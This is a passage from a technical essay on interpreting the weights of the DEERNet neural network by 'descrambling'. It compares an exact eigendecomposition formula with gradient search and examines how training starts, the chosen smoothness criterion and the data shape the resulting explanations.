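so there is always a way down. A worked example of the Brockett function in *Second order optimality on orthogonal Stiefel manifolds* (2018) includes wrongly ordered assignments with costs of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and all of them are saddle points, where the function falls in some directions and rises in others. A search may slow down near a saddle point, but the smoothness criterion has no false minimum in which it could get stuck.

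### How the basis settles as the dataset grows

T depends only on D, so changing the dataset changes the formula's P only through U. Sule and colleagues therefore study what happens to U as the dataset grows. Suppose the inputs x are independent draws from one distribution. Dividing SSᵀ by the number of inputs, N, leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, and by the law of large numbers

SSᵀ/N → M = W E[xxᵀ] Wᵀ,

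where E is the average over the distribution. The theorem states that P then converges to TUᵀ, where U now holds the eigenvectors of M.

The theorem assumes that the eigenvalues are distinct. If two were equal, every direction in a plane would be an eigenvector, and different samples could give different directions. Sule and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, because an arbitrarily small change to a matrix can separate equal eigenvalues.

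With a finite dataset, however, nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound on the error in a single eigenvector u:

‖û − u‖ ≤ 2√2 ‖M̂ − M‖ / gap.

Here û and M̂ are the estimates of u and M from the data, with the sign of û chosen to match u. The numerator contains the largest factor by which the error matrix M̂ − M can stretch a vector. The gap is the distance from the eigenvalue of u to the nearest other eigenvalue.

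For example, let M have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and suppose sampling error changes both zeros to 0.01. The eigenvectors turn by about 0.2 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1 instead, the same error turns them by about 32 degrees.

A version of the bound for groups of eigenvectors depends only on the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the remaining ones. Two components with nearly equal eigenvalues can therefore rotate a long way within their shared plane while the plane itself hardly moves. This rotation barely changes the smoothness criterion, because the factor θ′² − θ² is close to zero. As a result, two samples of the same kind of data can give clearly different descramblers P that are almost equally good by the criterion.

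### White inputs

The result is simplest for white inputs, which are uncorrelated and on average equally strong in every direction. Pure random noise with an average of zero is the standard example. For such inputs E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix, up to scaling, so M is simply WWᵀ. Writing the weights as W = UΣVᵀ gives

WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ.

The principal components of the preactivations are now the output directions of the weight matrix itself, and their strengths are the squared gains. The descrambled weights therefore tend to

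PW → TUᵀUΣVᵀ = TΣVᵀ.

Like any orthogonal basis change, this one changes only the output directions of W. The response to input direction vᵢ is now wave i instead of a scrambled pattern over the neurons. The input direction with the largest gain produces the flat wave, and the next two produce the waves with one cycle. T is the same for every network with a hidden layer of this width, so waves appear on the output side whatever the network has learned.

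In the two-neuron example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are white in this sense, and TΣVᵀ has rows (−0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, 1.41). The first column is the rough response to the input with gain 1, and the second is the flat response to the input with gain 2.

Sule and colleagues tested the formula's prediction on a different network, which estimates two decay times from a noisy sum of two exponential curves. They fed Gaussian noise to its first layer, computed the descrambler and took the SVD of the descrambled weights. The output directions were clean oscillations, as predicted.

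Signals other than noise can also be white. Sule and colleagues give the example of a pure oscillation whose frequency is equally likely to take any value over a whole number of periods. Each signal is perfectly regular, but the correlations between different samples average to zero over the random frequencies. Descrambling such a network's first layer on these signals gives the same result as descrambling it on noise.

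### Signals with noise

Real training data usually contain a signal s plus noise of size σ. The limit is then

M = W E[ssᵀ] Wᵀ + σ²WWᵀ.

If the noise dominates, the second term does too, and the principal components approach the output directions of W. Sule and colleagues use the eigenvector bound to estimate how far apart they still are:

error ≤ 2√2 ‖W E[ssᵀ] Wᵀ‖ / (σ² × gap).

Doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter. The gap is the smallest distance between any two eigenvalues of WWᵀ. These eigenvalues are squared gains, so small gains lead to tiny gaps. Gains of 2 and 1 are 3 apart after squaring, but gains of 0.02 and 0.01 are only 0.0003 apart. A single pair of close eigenvalues makes the bound for the whole matrix U very loose, even if the data determine the strongest components precisely.

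The 2023 derivation also applies a bound for one eigenvector to all of them at once. For 80 eigenvectors, adding up the individual errors could make the right-hand side about nine times larger, but the error still falls with the square of the noise.

DEERNet is far from this limit. When Sule and colleagues reproduced it, they set the signal-to-noise ratio to 10, which corresponds to σ = 0.1 and multiplies the bound by 100. The exact formula P = TUᵀ still applies to DEERNet's data, but U has to come from the preactivations, and the output directions of W cannot simply replace it. If U now stands for the output directions of W and U′ for the principal components of the data, the descrambled weights are

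PW = TU′ᵀUΣVᵀ.

The product U′ᵀU in the middle measures how much the data change the result from TΣVᵀ. If this product is close to the identity, the descrambler adds little more than a set of waves to the SVD of the weights.

### Does descrambling leave a convolution alone?

A convolutional layer slides the same small filter along the input, so its outputs are already in order. Sule and colleagues conclude from the white-input formula that descrambling with noise leaves such a layer unchanged if the filter moves one sample at a time, but this conclusion needs an extra condition.

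Their proof assumes that W is symmetric and that its waves are already ranked by gain. This is true for a symmetric filter that weakens each frequency more than the one below it. A filter that strengthens high frequencies reverses this order. For example, the matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) multiplies the flat signal (1, 1) by 1 and the rough signal (1, −1) by 2. With white inputs, its smoothness criterion is 8, the worst value any orthogonal P can give. Flipping the sign of the second neuron lowers it to 2, the best value.

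The criterion therefore tests whether a layer's strongest outputs are smooth, even if its neurons are already in a sensible order. A good high-pass filter fails this test, and descrambling would relabel the filter's roughest output as the smoothest wave.

### What each route needs

Both routes can start from the same summary of the data, SSᵀ, which is an 80 × 80 matrix for DEERNet's hidden layer. The direct route then calls a standard eigensolver once, sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and multiplies by T. Taking the SVD of S instead is more accurate, because squaring the gains to form SSᵀ can push the weakest components below the computer's rounding error.

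An eigensolver also works by repeated approximation, so the difference between calculating the basis and searching for it is partly in what the user has to set up. An eigensolver's user doesn't have to choose the starting point, parametrisation of rotations or stopping rule that the gradient method needs. Each gradient step also inverts I + Q and multiplies several 80 × 80 matrices, which takes roughly as much computation as a complete eigendecomposition of that size. An experiment is needed to show how close the two answers are in practice.

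Gradient search can use any differentiable criterion. Amey and colleagues leave the choice of criterion "entirely at the user's discretion" and suggest measures such as periodicity, monotonicity and Shannon entropy. The direct formula is more limited because it needs a criterion of the form ‖DPS‖². D can be any matrix, as long as it is the same for every signal, and T then holds the eigenvectors of the new DᵀD.

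This form also covers the criterion that Amey and colleagues used for DEERNet's second layer, which combines the smoothness of the hidden signals H = tanh(W₁X) with the smoothness of the weights W₂P⁻¹. For an orthogonal P, and with a weighting λ between the two terms, it equals

‖DPH‖² + λ‖DPW₂ᵀ‖² = Tr(PᵀDᵀDP(HHᵀ + λW₂ᵀW₂)).

This is again a Brockett function, so one eigendecomposition of HHᵀ + λW₂ᵀW₂ solves it. The tanh causes no difficulty here because the formula uses only the signals, not the steps that produced them, but it does prevent us from writing the answer in terms of the SVD of W₁. For such layers, Sule and colleagues replace the network with its best linear approximation around the average input. On a version of DEERNet, this gave descrambled matrices that looked similar to the exact ones, although neither was easy to interpret.

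A few other criteria have their own formulas. For networks whose inputs and outputs are both spectra, Amey and colleagues propose maximising the sum of the diagonal entries of PW, so that each output frequency resembles the matching input frequency. Sule and colleagues prove that the best orthogonal matrix is P = VUᵀ, which turns every output direction into the corresponding input direction. Each direction then contributes its full gain σᵢ to the sum, which is the most it can contribute. For the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), this P swaps the two neurons and gives a diagonal sum of 3.

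The Cayley search covers only rotations, so it cannot reach this exchange, which is a reflection. The best rotation gives a sum of only 1. In general, restricting the search to rotations lowers the best possible sum by twice the smallest gain, which hardly matters for a large layer with some very small gains.

Even a quadratic criterion may have no such formula. For example, Amey and colleagues also suggest maximising the sum of the squared diagonal entries of PW. Each row of P then has its own quadratic function, built from a different column of W, so no single eigendecomposition optimises all the rows together. Liang and colleagues note that most optimisation problems of this kind have no analytical solution. A gradient search can still find a candidate for P, but there is no known optimum to compare it with.

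## Do the two methods agree, and does the search start matter?

A gradient search and the formula P = TUᵀ minimise the same quantity, so they should reach the same lowest value. They may return different matrices P, because many matrices reach that value. Correct answers can differ only in certain ways, so any other difference means that at least one method has not reached a minimum.

### Two trillion families of minimisers

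DEERNet's hidden layer has 80 waves: a flat one, one that alternates in sign from each neuron to the next, and 39 sine–cosine pairs. If the principal components have distinct, non-zero strengths, every minimiser assigns them to the waves in the sorted order. The flat wave and the alternating wave can still each change sign, and each pair can still rotate by any angle or reflect, without changing the criterion value. For example, on a loop of four positions, the cosine (1, 0, −1, 0), the sine (0, 1, 0, −1) and their mixture (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) are the same wave in different positions, and all have a criterion value of 8.

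The 39 pairs give 39 free angles. The signs and reflections can be combined in 2⁴¹ ways, about two trillion, and each combination is a separate family of minimisers. Half of these families consist of rotations and half of reflections.

The choice of minimiser changes how PW looks. Rotating a pair slides its wave along the hidden layer, and each frequency can slide independently. Several waves add up to a sharp peak if their crests coincide, or a broad ripple if their crests lie apart. Both score the same on the smoothness criterion, so a feature's position in the hidden layer and its sharpness may reflect the choice of minimiser rather than the network.

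Amey and colleagues count circular shifts, overall signs and the phases of frequency components among the "insignificant details" of a descrambled matrix. This is fair for the picture they use to read the filters, because it shows only the absolute values of the Fourier transform, and sliding a wave changes its phase but not those values. Reflecting a pair swaps a positive frequency with the matching negative one, but they also symmetrise the picture, which should remove that difference. The filter bands and the cubic curve should therefore look the same for every exact minimiser, although the untransformed matrix PW may differ from one minimiser to another.

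### Where a search ends

In the two-neuron example, the criterion η = 5 − 3 sin 2α is lowest at 45 and −135 degrees. These angles are half a turn apart, so if P is the rotation by 45 degrees, the other minimiser is −P. The criterion is highest at −45 and 135 degrees.

Suppose a search starts at −44 degrees and each step moves α by a tenth of the slope, with angles measured in radians. The first step covers only 1.2 degrees because the curve is almost flat there. The steps then grow, and the search passes through −40, −34, −22, 3 and 37 degrees before settling at 45. A search from −46 degrees does the same in the opposite direction and settles at −135. The starts are 2 degrees apart, but the searches end at P and −P:

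| Search start | Search end | Rows of PW |
|---|---|---|
| −44° | 45° | (−0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, 1.41) |
| −46° | −135° | (0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −1.41) |
| −45° | −45° | (0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, −1.41) |

The slope at −45 degrees is exactly zero, so a search that starts there stays at the worst possible value. A search that starts slightly off −45 degrees moves away, because each early step multiplies its distance from that angle by about 2.2. If it starts only 0.001 degrees away, it takes about nine steps to get one degree away.

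In larger layers, saddle points cause the same kind of delay. Since the smoothness criterion has no false minima, a search that keeps going downhill ends at a minimiser unless it lands exactly on a saddle. The starting point then affects which signs and phases the search finds and how long it takes, but not the final value of η.

The start also determines whether the search ends at a rotation or a reflection, because gradient descent cannot jump from one to the other. Amey and colleagues make this point about gradient descent in their supplement, where they discuss network training. This does no harm for the smoothness criterion, because some rotations and some reflections minimise it.

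### A start that can mislead

The usual start, P = I, is itself a stationary point for some layers. The earlier example of a filter that strengthens high frequencies has a weight matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). With white inputs, rotating its outputs by α gives

η = 8 − 6 sin²α.

The slope is zero at α = 0, where η has its highest value, 8. A gradient search started at P = I would not move, so the user might conclude that the layer was already in its most readable order. The eigensolver would find the minimum of 2.

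The same happens in any layer that applies one filter around a closed loop, if its inputs are white. The principal components of such a layer are already waves, and the slope is zero whenever every component is a wave, in any order. Sule and colleagues conclude that descrambling with noise leaves a convolutional layer unchanged. This is false for a high-pass filter, but a search from P = I would appear to confirm it even there. With a finite sample of noise, the slope would be small rather than zero, so the search would eventually move away from P = I, but a loose stopping rule could end it first. Starting from a random orthogonal matrix avoids the problem.

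DEERNet's first layer is fully connected and its neurons have no order, so P = I is very unlikely to be a stationary point there.

### Comparing descramblers of one layer

Suppose a researcher computes the descrambler of DEERNet's first layer with an eigensolver and with two gradient searches, one starting at P = I and the other at P = T. The searches could use projected gradient descent, which takes a downhill step and then replaces the result with a nearby orthogonal matrix.

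Starting from P = T turns each neuron into a wave, and the first neuron becomes the flat wave. P = T is the exact answer in the two-neuron example, because the principal components there are the neurons. In a scrambled layer the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so we have no general reason to expect T to be closer to a minimiser than the identity matrix I.

Even if all three calculations reach exact minimisers, their matrices P will generally differ in sign and phase, so comparing them entry by entry would be misleading. A more useful measure is the share of PW's squared norm outside a band of low output frequencies, such as −10 to 10 cycles across the layer.

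### Why different P can give similar PW

The descrambler P is a sum of 80 pieces of equal size, one for each principal component. Each piece picks out its component and replaces it with a wave. But in PW the pieces can differ greatly in size, because some components may correspond to much larger weights than others.

The band from −10 to 10 contains the flat wave and ten pairs, so an exact minimiser places the 21 strongest components there. If the other 59 components hold only a small share of the weights' squared norm, almost three-quarters of P has hardly any effect on PW. Two descramblers can then differ completely on those 59 components and still give almost the same PW.

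This doesn't apply to the 21 strong components. Different starts should generally give them different signs and phases, which would appear in PW as inverted or shifted waves. Two patterns of interlocking waves may still look alike, and a plot of absolute Fourier values would hide the shifts. A better comparison would first align the signs and phases, then measure how much the products still differ.

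### How to tell whether a search has finished

The share outside the band can also show whether a search has stopped too early.

Take two principal components, u and u′, that an exact minimiser assigns to the waves with k cycles. The squared size of PW at that frequency is

‖Wᵀu‖² + ‖Wᵀu′‖².

Flipping a sign or rotating the pair leaves this sum unchanged, because both preserve total squared length. The sum depends on the weights and the data but not on the solver, so every exact minimiser has the same share outside the band, provided that the components have distinct strengths. Limiting the input frequencies to the same band would not affect this argument, because P acts only on the output side.

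If a search and the eigensolver give clearly different shares for the same data, at least one of them did not reach an exact minimiser. Most likely, the search stopped early.

A lower share outside the band does not prove that a descrambler is better, because the share is not the criterion being minimised. An unfinished search could even produce a lower share than an exact minimiser. The argument requires only that exact minimisers have equal shares.

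An unfinished search might explain why one published reproduction was noisier than the original. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sule and colleagues trained and descrambled DEERNet with the software package that Amey and colleagues had published. Their pictures matched the originals only up to some noise, and the notch and cubic pattern were much less clear. Weights left at high output frequencies would look like this kind of noise. But Sule and colleagues had trained a new network, which could differ from the original for other reasons.

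### Why the last part of the search is slow

Suppose a search has almost reached a minimiser, but two components are still mixed by a small angle φ. One has strength θ² and belongs on a wave with roughness ω, and the other has a lower strength θ′² and belongs on a rougher wave, ω′. The mixing raises the criterion by

Δ sin²φ, where Δ = (ω′ − ω)(θ² − θ′²).

For small angles the slope is about 2Δφ, so a gradient step of size h changes the angle from φ to φ(1 − 2hΔ). A larger h would speed up the search, but the same h applies to every pair of components. If h exceeds 1/Δ for the pair with the largest Δ, each step moves that pair's angle past zero to a larger angle on the other side, and the search becomes unstable.

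Δ can vary enormously. Roughness grows with the fourth power of the number of cycles, so if a wave with one cycle has roughness 1, waves with 10, 11 and 40 cycles have roughness 10,000, 14,641 and 2,560,000. To show the scale with invented strengths, suppose the strongest component has strength 1 and the two components on either side of the band's edge have strengths 0.002 and 0.001. The largest Δ is then about 2,560,000, and Δ at the edge is 4.6. Even with the largest stable step, plain gradient descent would need roughly 190,000 steps to halve the angle between the two components at the edge.

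A stopping rule based on the slope may end the search too early, because the slope is small when Δ is small, even if φ is not. The search would sort the strong components early and leave the weak ones mixed. The resulting PW would have the right main features but too much of its weight at high frequencies.

Amey and colleagues recommend the L-BFGS optimiser, which estimates these differences in curvature and should need far fewer steps. The figure of 190,000 steps therefore doesn't apply to the original procedure.

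### When the inference fails

Two methods could give different shares even if both have finished, if two components have exactly the same strength. Exchanging those components leaves η unchanged, but they may correspond to weights of different sizes, because a component's strength also depends on how often the data excite it. If one is inside the band and the other outside, exchanging them could then change the share.

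Such a tie matters only if it crosses the edge of the band. If the two strengths are only nearly equal, a search that swaps the components has not reached an exact minimiser, but its η may be so close to the lowest value that the difference does not matter in practice.

Components with zero strength are less of a concern. They can occupy any of the remaining waves without affecting η, but if the data contain noise of size σ, the average strength of a component u is at least

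σ²‖Wᵀu‖².

A component with zero strength therefore has zero weights and adds nothing to PW. DEERNet's training data do contain noise.

The shares could also differ simply because, for example, each method used a different sample of signals. Comparing the final η of each run with the exact minimum, θ₁²ω₁ + θ₂²ω₂ + …, would show whether the searches had finished. Computing TᵀPU for each result would show which components are still mixed. For an exact minimiser with distinct strengths, all the large entries lie in blocks of size one or two along the diagonal, so large entries elsewhere indicate mixing.

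Two very different matrices can have the same share outside the band, so equal shares would not prove that the two methods agree. The share also gives little information about the cube root that Amey and colleagues saw in the first layer, because the cube root depends on how input frequencies map onto output frequencies inside the band.

### Changing the coordinates of the search

Rewriting P in other coordinates cannot change which matrices are minimisers, but it can change the path and speed of the search. The 2023 paper by Sule and colleagues defines a rescaled descrambler as TᵀPU, where U holds the output directions of W. Because this only multiplies P by two fixed orthogonal matrices, projected gradient descent produces the same descramblers in both coordinate systems if it starts at the matching point and uses the same step size. Starting from the identity matrix in the rescaled coordinates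 is therefore equivalent to starting from P = TUᵀ in the original ones.

The Cayley transform has a larger effect because it stretches some parts of the space more than others. For two neurons, the angle of rotation is 2 arctan q, so a small change in q changes the angle by 2/(1 + q²) times as much. This factor affects both the slope with respect to q and the conversion of the step back into an angle. For the same slope with respect to the angle, plain gradient descent therefore moves about 10,000 times more slowly at q = 10, or 169 degrees, than at q = 0. A search that has to pass near a half turn can slow down so much that it seems to have finished.

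### Criteria without a formula

For smoothness, the result of any search can be compared with the exact minimum. No such comparison is available for the speech network that Amey and colleagues descrambled. They maximised the sum of the squared diagonal entries of PW. No general formula is known for that maximum, and the proof that smoothness has no false minima does not apply to this sum.

Amey and colleagues' search moved only about half of the norm of the speech network's first weight matrix onto the main diagonal. Much of the rest lay on other diagonals, which they interpret as the layer combining frequencies from different moments of the recording. They may be right, but the search could also have left weights off the main diagonal because it stopped at a local maximum. They describe one result and do not compare starting points. Repeating the search from many random orthogonal matrices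 would show whether it can reach a higher sum and, if so, whether the other diagonals remain.

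## Does the explanation change when the network is trained from a different start?

Every DEERNet starts training from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data end up with different weight matrices. Researchers seem to disagree about whether the explanations differ too. Amey and colleagues descrambled 100 independently trained networks, whose differing outputs DEERNet uses to put error bars on its answers. They report the same interpretation for all 100, apart from circular shifts along the hidden layer, overall signs and the phases of individual waves. Sule and colleagues, however, conclude that explanations "depend considerably" on several things, including the initialisation.

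Amey and colleagues looked at 100 networks but give no numerical measure of how well the networks agree. Sule and colleagues base their conclusion about the starting point of training on a theory of networks without a nonlinear function, and they did not compare separately trained DEERNets.

### How the training start leaves a rotation in the weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how the linear network y = W₂W₁x learns. The outcome depends on how each input varies with each output over the training data. These correlations form a matrix Σ with the SVD Σ = UCVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix C holds their strengths, the singular values.

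Sule and colleagues combine this theory with descrambling under four assumptions:

- The network has two weight matrices and no nonlinear function.
- Training lowers the mean squared error by gradient descent in very small steps.
- The principal components of the inputs are the input directions V. White inputs satisfy this automatically.
- Before training, the weights already have the form W₁ = RD₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UD₂Rᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is any orthogonal matrix.

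Under the last assumption, each input direction leads to one direction in the hidden layer and from there to the matching output direction. R determines which hidden direction each one uses. If Σₓ = VΛₓVᵀ is the autocorrelation matrix of the inputs, the downhill direction for W₁ is

W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ) = RΛ₂(C − Λ₂Λ₁Λₓ)Vᵀ.

Everything between R and Vᵀ is diagonal, so a training step changes the gains but not R or V. The same holds for W₂. Throughout training, therefore,

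W₁ = RΛ₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UΛ₂Rᵀ.

The network's output, UΛ₂Λ₁Vᵀx, doesn't depend on R, so every choice of R gives the same error. Training leaves R at its initial value.

Ordinary random weights don't have this special form. But in simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that their solution closely matched linear networks trained from small random weights. It also roughly matched a tanh network with 32 hidden neurons, although they warn that this match probably depends on the task. They compared how fast each strength grew, not the weights themselves. Sule and colleagues call the assumption about the inputs "quite restrictive", but they cite simulations in which small departures from it did little harm.

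### Reading layer two in layer one's basis

Number the directions from strongest to weakest. The principal components of the first layer's preactivations are then the columns of R, so the smoothness formula gives P₁ = TRᵀ and

P₁W₁ = TRᵀRΛ₁Vᵀ = TΛ₁Vᵀ.

R has disappeared, and the input directions V come from the data. For the second layer, the formula gives P₂ = TUᵀ, where T now has the width of the output, and

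P₂W₂ = TΛ₂Rᵀ.

This matrix still contains R, so two training starts give two different pictures of the second layer.

But P₂ rewrites the output side of W₂, and in DEERNet only the hidden side is scrambled. If we rewrite that side in the basis already chosen for layer one, we get

W₂P₁⁻¹ = UΛ₂Rᵀ(TRᵀ)⁻¹ = UΛ₂RᵀRTᵀ = UΛ₂Tᵀ,

and R cancels. Sule and colleagues do not state this result, which is a deduction from their formulas. The hidden side now contains only T, the same set of waves for every network of that width.

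For example, suppose a linear network with white inputs multiplies its first input by 4 and its second by 1. Each layer has gains of 2 and 1. In one training run, R is the identity, and in the other it is the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The table lists the rows of each matrix.

| Matrix | First training start | Second training start |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.2, −0.8), (1.6, 0.6) |
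| W₂ | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.2, 1.6), (−0.8, 0.6) |
| P₁W₁ | (1.41, −0.71), (1.41, 0.71) | (1.41, −0.71), (1.41, 0.71) |
| P₂W₂ | (1.41, −0.71), (1.41, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71), (0.28, 1.56) |
| W₂P₁⁻¹ | (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) |

The cancellation works for any two linear networks that differ by a rotation or reflection, whatever their training data. If the second network has weights RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ, its preactivations are those of the first network multiplied by R. Its descrambler is therefore P₁Rᵀ, and the product P₁Rᵀ · RW₁ equals P₁W₁, as in the first network. The results can still differ only in the signs and phases that the smoothness criterion leaves free, which are the exceptions Amey and colleagues list.

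Both claims can therefore be true. The matrix P₂W₂ depends on the training start, but Amey and colleagues read layer two from its hidden side, where R can cancel. Sule and colleagues looked for polynomials in DEERNet's second layer using the principal components of its preactivations. In the linear theory, these are the columns of U, which don't contain R either.

### Differences that descrambling cannot remove

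Two linear networks can compute the same function and still differ by more than a rotation. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a more general solution in which any invertible matrix Q can replace R, with Q⁻¹ replacing Rᵀ. Q may stretch the hidden layer as well as rotate it. If training starts from small weights, Q is close to a rotation or reflection.

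The 2013 theory explains why the size of the starting weights matters. If a direction has gain a in layer one and gain b in layer two, gradient descent in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. Two gains that start near zero therefore end nearly equal.

In the example above, the second direction has gains 1 and 1. If its gains had started at about 4 and 0, they would have ended at about 4 and ¼, which have the same product. This direction would then be the strongest in the hidden layer, and the descrambler would turn it into the flat wave instead of the rough one. The picture of layer one would change even though the network computed the same function.

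In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks trained from small initial weights had different individual neurons, but the similarities between their responses to different inputs were nearly identical. Two networks trained from large initial weights learned the same function, but these similarities differed between them.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every solution of a two-layer linear network. Those with the smallest total squared weights differ only by an orthogonal matrix. Other solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden responses, including one in the shape of an elephant. Training on noisy inputs does not rule out such arrangements, so the noise in DEERNet's training data does not ensure that its networks differ only by a rotation. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights would leave only hidden responses that differ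 by an orthogonal matrix.

### What tanh changes

In DEERNet, W₂ acts on tanh(W₁x) instead of W₁x. Replacing the weights with RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ gives

W₂Rᵀ tanh(RW₁x),

which for a general R is close to the original W₂ tanh(W₁x) only if the preactivations are small. Otherwise, changing R changes the output, so training can favour one R over another. The cancellation is therefore only approximate. Amey and colleagues also used a separate descrambler for layer two, which need not equal P₁.

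Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, study networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, meaning that every neuron has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. If two such networks compute the same function, their hidden layers differ only in the order and signs of the neurons. These changes are orthogonal and have the same effect before or after tanh, so descrambling would remove them exactly.

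Separately trained DEERNets don't compute exactly the same function, so the differences between their answers give error bars. Bioli and colleagues also show that as one network's function approaches another's, their weights must approach each other too, up to order and signs. But we can't tell from the theorem how close two functions must be before their weights look alike.

Experiments on other networks give mixed results. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that orthogonal matrices aligned the responses of separately trained convolutional networks well, but worked less well for ResNet18, a deeper image network. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starts led to six solutions in two families. The similarities between hidden responses in one family were nearly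 uncorrelated with those in the other, so no rotation could align the two families' responses.

### The three-layer DEERNet

Amey and colleagues also descrambled a DEERNet with three weight matrices. The first again filters the signal, and the last converts it into distances. The middle matrix inverts the phases of some of the waves it receives. In its Fourier picture, the frequencies of the inverted waves lie on the antidiagonal, while the others lie on the main diagonal.

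One proposed explanation starts from the claim that the DEER integral is an orthogonal transformation if we measure lengths in a suitable way. Gradient descent cannot jump between rotations and reflections, so if a random start puts the network on the wrong side, the middle layer learns phase inversions that bridge the two. A network that started on the right side would not need them. If this account is right, the explanation of the middle layer depends on where training starts.

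Amey and colleagues tested the explanation by checking the sign of the weight matrix's determinant, which is positive for a rotation and negative for a reflection. It was negative, as they expected. But a random square matrix also has a negative determinant half the time, because exchanging two of its rows flips the sign and both versions are equally likely. One negative result can therefore at most double the odds in favour of the explanation.

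The sign of the middle matrix's determinant also gives no information about what the network computes. Swapping two neurons in the second hidden layer swaps two rows of that matrix, which changes the sign but leaves every output the same.

The network also probably does not need a bridge. Training does not keep weight matrices orthogonal, and a matrix with more columns than rows can change in more ways. For example, the number 1 cannot change continuously to −1 without passing through zero, but the row (1, 0) can rotate through (0, 1) to (−1, 0) without ever becoming zero. Bioli and colleagues prove that the functions of their tanh networks form one connected set unless the input and output are both single numbers. Their proof covers two-layer networks, not the three-layer DEERNet, and a connected set does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a path between solutions. Still, the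 result makes a barrier between two kinds of solution less plausible.

The inversions could instead come from the search for a basis, because reflecting a sine–cosine pair does not change the smoothness criterion. If the search reflects a pair on one side of the middle matrix but not on the other, that frequency moves from the diagonal to the antidiagonal. Researchers could check this by descrambling the same trained network several times, starting the search from a different point each time. If the inverted frequencies differ between runs, the pattern is not a property of the network.

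### A test with many training starts

Researchers could test the 100-network claim by training many DEERNets on the same data from different random starting weights. They should compute every descrambler with the same eigensolver and signals, so that differences in how the descramblers were computed are not mistaken for differences between networks.

Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard measure, can test without a descrambler whether two networks differ by a rotation or reflection. It finds the orthogonal matrix R that brings RW₁ closest to the other network's first weight matrix, then measures the remaining distance. If they do differ this way, the same R should also bring W₂Rᵀ close to the other network's second weight matrix.

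Comparing the descrambled weights requires a stricter alignment, because an unrestricted R would undo the choice of basis. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that researchers can adapt Procrustes to ignore only a chosen set of transformations. The alignment should be allowed only to flip signs and to rotate or reflect sine–cosine pairs. Dividing the remaining distance by the size of the matrices gives one number for each pair of networks, or 4,950 numbers for 100 networks. Components with nearly equal strengths mix easily, so they need separate treatment.

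Two networks may both contain a low-pass filter but block different frequencies, so researchers should report the edges of each filter band and the exponent of the frequency curve for every network. They should also descramble untrained networks as a baseline, because T puts the same waves into every hidden layer, so some agreement would appear even between random weights.

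## How much of the explanation comes from the criterion and the data?

The smoothness criterion puts waves into every layer it descrambles, whether or not the layer has been trained. When the inputs are white, the descrambled weights are TΣVᵀ, and only the gains Σ and the input directions V come from the network's weights. When the inputs are not white, the data also help determine which component of the layer becomes which wave.

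Changing D changes the descrambled weights of the same layer. Suppose D is diagonal with entries 1, 2, 3, …, so that the criterion penalises signal more heavily in later positions instead of penalising roughness. The eigenvectors of DᵀD are then single positions, T is the identity matrix, and the descrambled weights are ΣVᵀ. Each row is an input direction multiplied by its gain, and the output side has no waves.

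No orthogonal P can change the matrix WᵀW, because

(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW = VΣ²Vᵀ.

If we can check a claim about a layer from WᵀW, the claim doesn't depend on the criterion. We can check how strongly the layer responds to each input frequency this way, but not the shape of the response across the hidden neurons.

### Which singular vectors are scrambled?

Scrambling the hidden neurons doesn't change V in the SVD of layer one. The entries in each column of V follow the order of the input, which for DEERNet is time, so anyone can plot the columns as signals without choosing a criterion. Amey and colleagues argue that descrambling has to come before the SVD, because a scrambled matrix has scrambled singular vectors and its SVD reveals only the rank. This is too strong for the input side of layer one, as it was for the output side of layer two.

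The argument does hold for the middle layers of deeper networks. The middle matrix of the three-layer DEERNet has scrambled neurons on both sides, so both sets of singular vectors are scrambled. Only the gains (the singular values) are unchanged, but they still give more information than the rank alone.

### The sinusoids in DEERNet's second layer

Amey and colleagues concluded from the distorted sinusoids in DEERNet's second layer that the network had learned frequency-division multiplexing. This technique from communications engineering sends several messages through one channel by giving each its own frequency.

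The criterion probably supplied most of these sinusoids. Take only the term that smooths W₂ along its hidden side, and let W₂ = UΣVᵀ. The best orthogonal matrix is then P = TVᵀ, which gives

W₂P⁻¹ = UΣVᵀVTᵀ = UΣTᵀ.

The input directions are now exactly the columns of T. The same would happen if W₂ contained random numbers, so we couldn't infer anything about what the network had learned from perfect sinusoids.

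The other term smooths the hidden signals. If H holds the principal components of those signals, this term alone gives P = THᵀ, and the input directions become THᵀV. They are clean waves only if HᵀV is close to the identity matrix, apart from signs, which means that the strongest patterns in the hidden signals are also the ones W₂ amplifies most. This alignment between layers is a real property of a network and its data, and the linear theory of training predicts it. Keeley's thesis reports the same interpretation using only the signal term, which suggests that DEERNet's layers are at least roughly aligned.

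The distortion of the sinusoids may have a similar origin. Amey and colleagues attribute it to imperfect training, but a mismatch between H and V would also produce it. Computing HᵀV would measure the mismatch directly, without using the sinusoids.

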